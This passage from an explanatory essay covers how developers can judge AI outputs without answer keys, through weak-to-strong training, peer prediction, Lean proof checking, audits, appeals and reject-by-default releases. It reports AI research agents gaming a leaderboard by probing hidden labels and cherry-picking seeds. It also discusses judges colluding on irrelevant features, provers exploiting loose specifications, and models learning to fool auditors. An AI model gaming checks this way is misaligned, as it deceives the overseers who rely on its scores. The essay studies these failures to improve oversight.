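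AI agents have since found better methods. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave the problem to nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, with a half-billion-parameter model as the teacher and a 4-billion-parameter model as the student. Two of the human researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and recovered 23% of the gap on a dataset of chat preferences. The agents recovered 97% in five days, for about $18,000. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method also recovered 94% of the gap in mathematics and 47% in coding. The second-best recovered 75% in mathematics but made the coding results worse.

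One of the agents' methods modelled the teacher's errors, much as Lang and Forré suggest doing for people. It used the teacher's confidence and the strong model's own answers to estimate how often the teacher was wrong on different kinds of example, and then corrected the labels. This recovered 78% of the gap in the small experiment. When Wen and colleagues tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, the gain was half a percentage point, which could have been chance. They suspect that their way of getting answers from the larger model was too crude.

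In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on a weak teacher's labels for one collection of preferences and tested them on others. A model could beat its teacher on the original collection and still do badly elsewhere. Keeping the model's internal representations close to those it had before training reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it. One model trained this way beat its teacher by 0.3 points on the original collection and by 4.7 on a second, but did 2.6 points worse than the teacher on a third.

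All of these researchers could tell how well their students had done because they had the correct labels. Without those labels, nobody can calculate the ceiling or the share of the gap recovered. Burns and colleagues acknowledge that correct labels won't exist for tasks that people can't evaluate. For those tasks, it is unclear how a developer would know whether a student had surpassed its human teachers or just disagreed with them.

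A method that works where answers are available may not work elsewhere. Le and colleagues' results show that methods can fail to transfer even between two collections of helpfulness ratings. Bowkis and colleagues make the same point about automated alignment research, where the developer would have to predict how training on easier tasks carries over to hard ones.

A student could also learn to predict its teacher's answers, including the mistakes. Burns and colleagues warn that their experiments may understate how likely this is, because GPT-4 may have been poor at predicting a much smaller model's mistakes, while future models will probably be good at predicting human judgments. If human raters consistently overrate confident answers, a model that predicts the raters' judgments will fit the training labels better than one that predicts the truth.

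The reward curve, which a developer can see without an answer key, might provide some evidence of whether a model is learning. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) studied reinforcement learning with scarce data, noisy rewards or substitute rewards. Models whose reward rose slowly also improved on new problems, while those that quickly reached the maximum tended to memorise. But a slow rise isn't proof of learning, since the reward in Kenton and colleagues' single-player runs kept rising while accuracy fell.

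Even correct labels don't guarantee a trustworthy score. Wen and colleagues hid the test labels from their agents but let them submit predictions as often as they liked. Some agents changed one prediction at a time and worked out the correct label from whether the score rose. Others tried many random starting points and kept the one that scored highest. On the coding task, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked, so they didn't need the teacher or the student. The researchers hadn't predicted any of these tricks. Anthropic reports that the researchers detected and disqualified such entries, but they had to inspect the methods as well as the scores.

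### Rewarding agreement when nobody knows the answer

Economists originally developed *peer prediction* for settings such as product reviews, where there is no known correct answer to check reports against. It pays people according to how well their reports predict other people's reports. If it paid for simple agreement, everyone could earn the maximum by always giving the same verdict, so one version subtracts the agreement that two judges show on unrelated items.

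Suppose half of a set of answers are good, and two judges who read carefully are each right 80% of the time, independently of each other. They agree on the same answer with probability

0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68

If we compare one judge's verdict on one answer with the other's verdict on a different answer, they agree half the time, so each judge's average reward is 0.68 − 0.50 = 0.18. Judges who guess earn nothing. Judges who both pass everything also earn nothing, because they agree 100% of the time on different answers as well as on the same one.

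Judges can earn more than they would by judging honestly if they agree on something that varies from answer to answer but has nothing to do with quality. Suppose half the answers are long, and length is unrelated to quality. If both judges pass the long answers and fail the rest, their verdicts always match on the same answer and match half the time on different answers. Each judge earns 0.50, nearly three times the reward for honest judging. A single judge who switched to length while the other stayed honest would earn nothing, so honest judging can be stable once established. But AI judges trained on similar data might all start with the same preference for length.

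The scoring also doesn't distinguish honest judges from judges who reverse every verdict. Two judges who both call good answers bad and bad answers good still agree 68% of the time and earn 0.18.

Wen and colleagues' agents ran into the same two difficulties with a related method, which uses a model's agreement with itself. The method searched the strong model's internal activity for a pattern that gave consistent answers when the order of two options changed. The pattern alone doesn't show which end means "better", so the method used the weak teacher's labels to decide. It then adjusted the model to give confident answers that stayed the same in either order. This recovered 93% of the gap on chat preferences, so consistency evidently carried useful information there. But a model that always confidently chose the longer option would also pass the consistency test.

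Agreement was also a good guide in the mathematics experiment, where one agent noticed that the most common answer to each problem was usually right and told the strong model to choose it. This works as long as wrong answers differ from one another. But the leading models that Hossain and colleagues tested as judges made many of the same mistakes, and rewarding such models for agreeing could make those mistakes more common. An expert could check a few answers to see whether agreement tracked quality, but only on questions the expert can judge.

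### A proof checker as the judge

On some tasks, a developer can replace the judge with a mechanical check. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's AI model Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026). The proof was 17 million lines long, too long for anyone to review by hand, but it was written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks that every step follows from the definitions, the axioms and earlier steps. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

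Persuasive or confident writing can't get a false step past Lean. The checking program could have a bug, but other people can run the proof through independently written checkers. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026), Michael Rubinstein reports that his own computer checks confirmed the result, along with a later version of only 76,000 lines.

Lean can't check that the formal statement says what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which for some complex numbers s is the sum

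ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …

Mathematicians extend the function to other values of s, where this sum doesn't settle on a finite number. The hypothesis is that ζ(s) is zero only at −2, −4, −6 and so on, or where the real part of s is exactly 1/2. If someone accidentally restricted the formal statement to values of s for which the sum works, it would be trivially true, because the function has no zeros there. Lean would accept a short proof of that statement, but the real hypothesis would remain unproved.

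People therefore still have to read the statement and the definitions it uses, and check that the proof doesn't assume extra axioms. This takes far less work than reading millions of lines. It also helps that mathematicians have used the Riemann hypothesis since 1859 and agree on what it means.

Software is harder because someone usually has to write the statement from scratch. A programmer might ask for a proof that a sorting program always returns a list in the right order. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies this. The statement also has to require that the output contain the same items as the input, and such conditions are easy to forget for a large program. An AI system trained to produce proofs would have an incentive to exploit the omission, and the checker would pass its work every time.

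For fuzzy tasks there may be no statement to prove. A checker could confirm that a museum exhibition has exactly five artefacts, but not that they would interest visitors. Similarly, a developer could prove that a system satisfies a formal definition of safety, but people would still have to decide whether the definition covers the harms they care about. That decision resembles the overall safety assessments that Bowkis and colleagues worry about. A proof would at least remove mistakes in the steps between the definition and the conclusion.

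### Audits, appeals and rejection by default

Where no mechanical check exists, a developer can have experts audit a small random sample of verdicts, spending a long time on it. If they review 300 verdicts and find no mistakes, the developer can be about 95% confident that the judge errs less than 1% of the time on such cases. An audit can catch systematic errors as well as random ones. It can also reveal capture, since the party being judged doesn't choose which cases the experts see. But it won't catch errors that the experts also make, and it is unlikely to find rare ones. A sample of 300 has only about a 0.3% chance of including a mistake that happens once in 100,000 verdicts.

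Audits can also discourage cheating. Suppose a false pass earns an AI system one point, and auditors review 1% of passes and always recognise a false one. Cheating stops paying if the penalty is above 99 points, because

0.01 × 99 = 0.99 × 1

With so much at stake, though, training would also favour answers that fool the auditors.

Appeals direct the experts' time to cases where someone has noticed a mistake. They work best for false fails, because the party being judged wants them overturned and can often explain what went wrong. Nobody who benefits from a false pass has a reason to report it. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right, and the judge misjudges 10% of the right answers and 10% of the wrong ones. The judge passes 54 right answers and four wrong ones, for a score of 58. If the developer successfully appeals every false fail, the score rises to 64, which is further from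 the true score of 60 than before. Appeals therefore also need someone with a reason to challenge passes, like the critic in a debate.

Overturning a verdict is useful only if it also undoes the consequences. A developer can correct a published score in minutes, but a model that has learned from a bad reward may need retraining. If a mistaken safety assessment leads to the release of a dangerous system, finding the mistake later might not help.

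For decisions like that, a developer can reject by default, releasing a system only if the judges clearly approve it. This catches errors that come with visible doubt or disagreement. Suppose each of two judges approves 90% of safe systems and 20% of dangerous ones, and both must approve a release. If their errors are independent, they approve 81% of safe systems and only 4% of dangerous ones. If they make the same mistakes, 20% of dangerous systems still pass, because both judges clearly approve them.

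Rejection also has to be the safer option. A programmer whose code change is rejected can revise it and try again the next day. But if a chatbot withholds every medical answer that its judge isn't sure about, someone asking what to do about an overdose may not get help in time.
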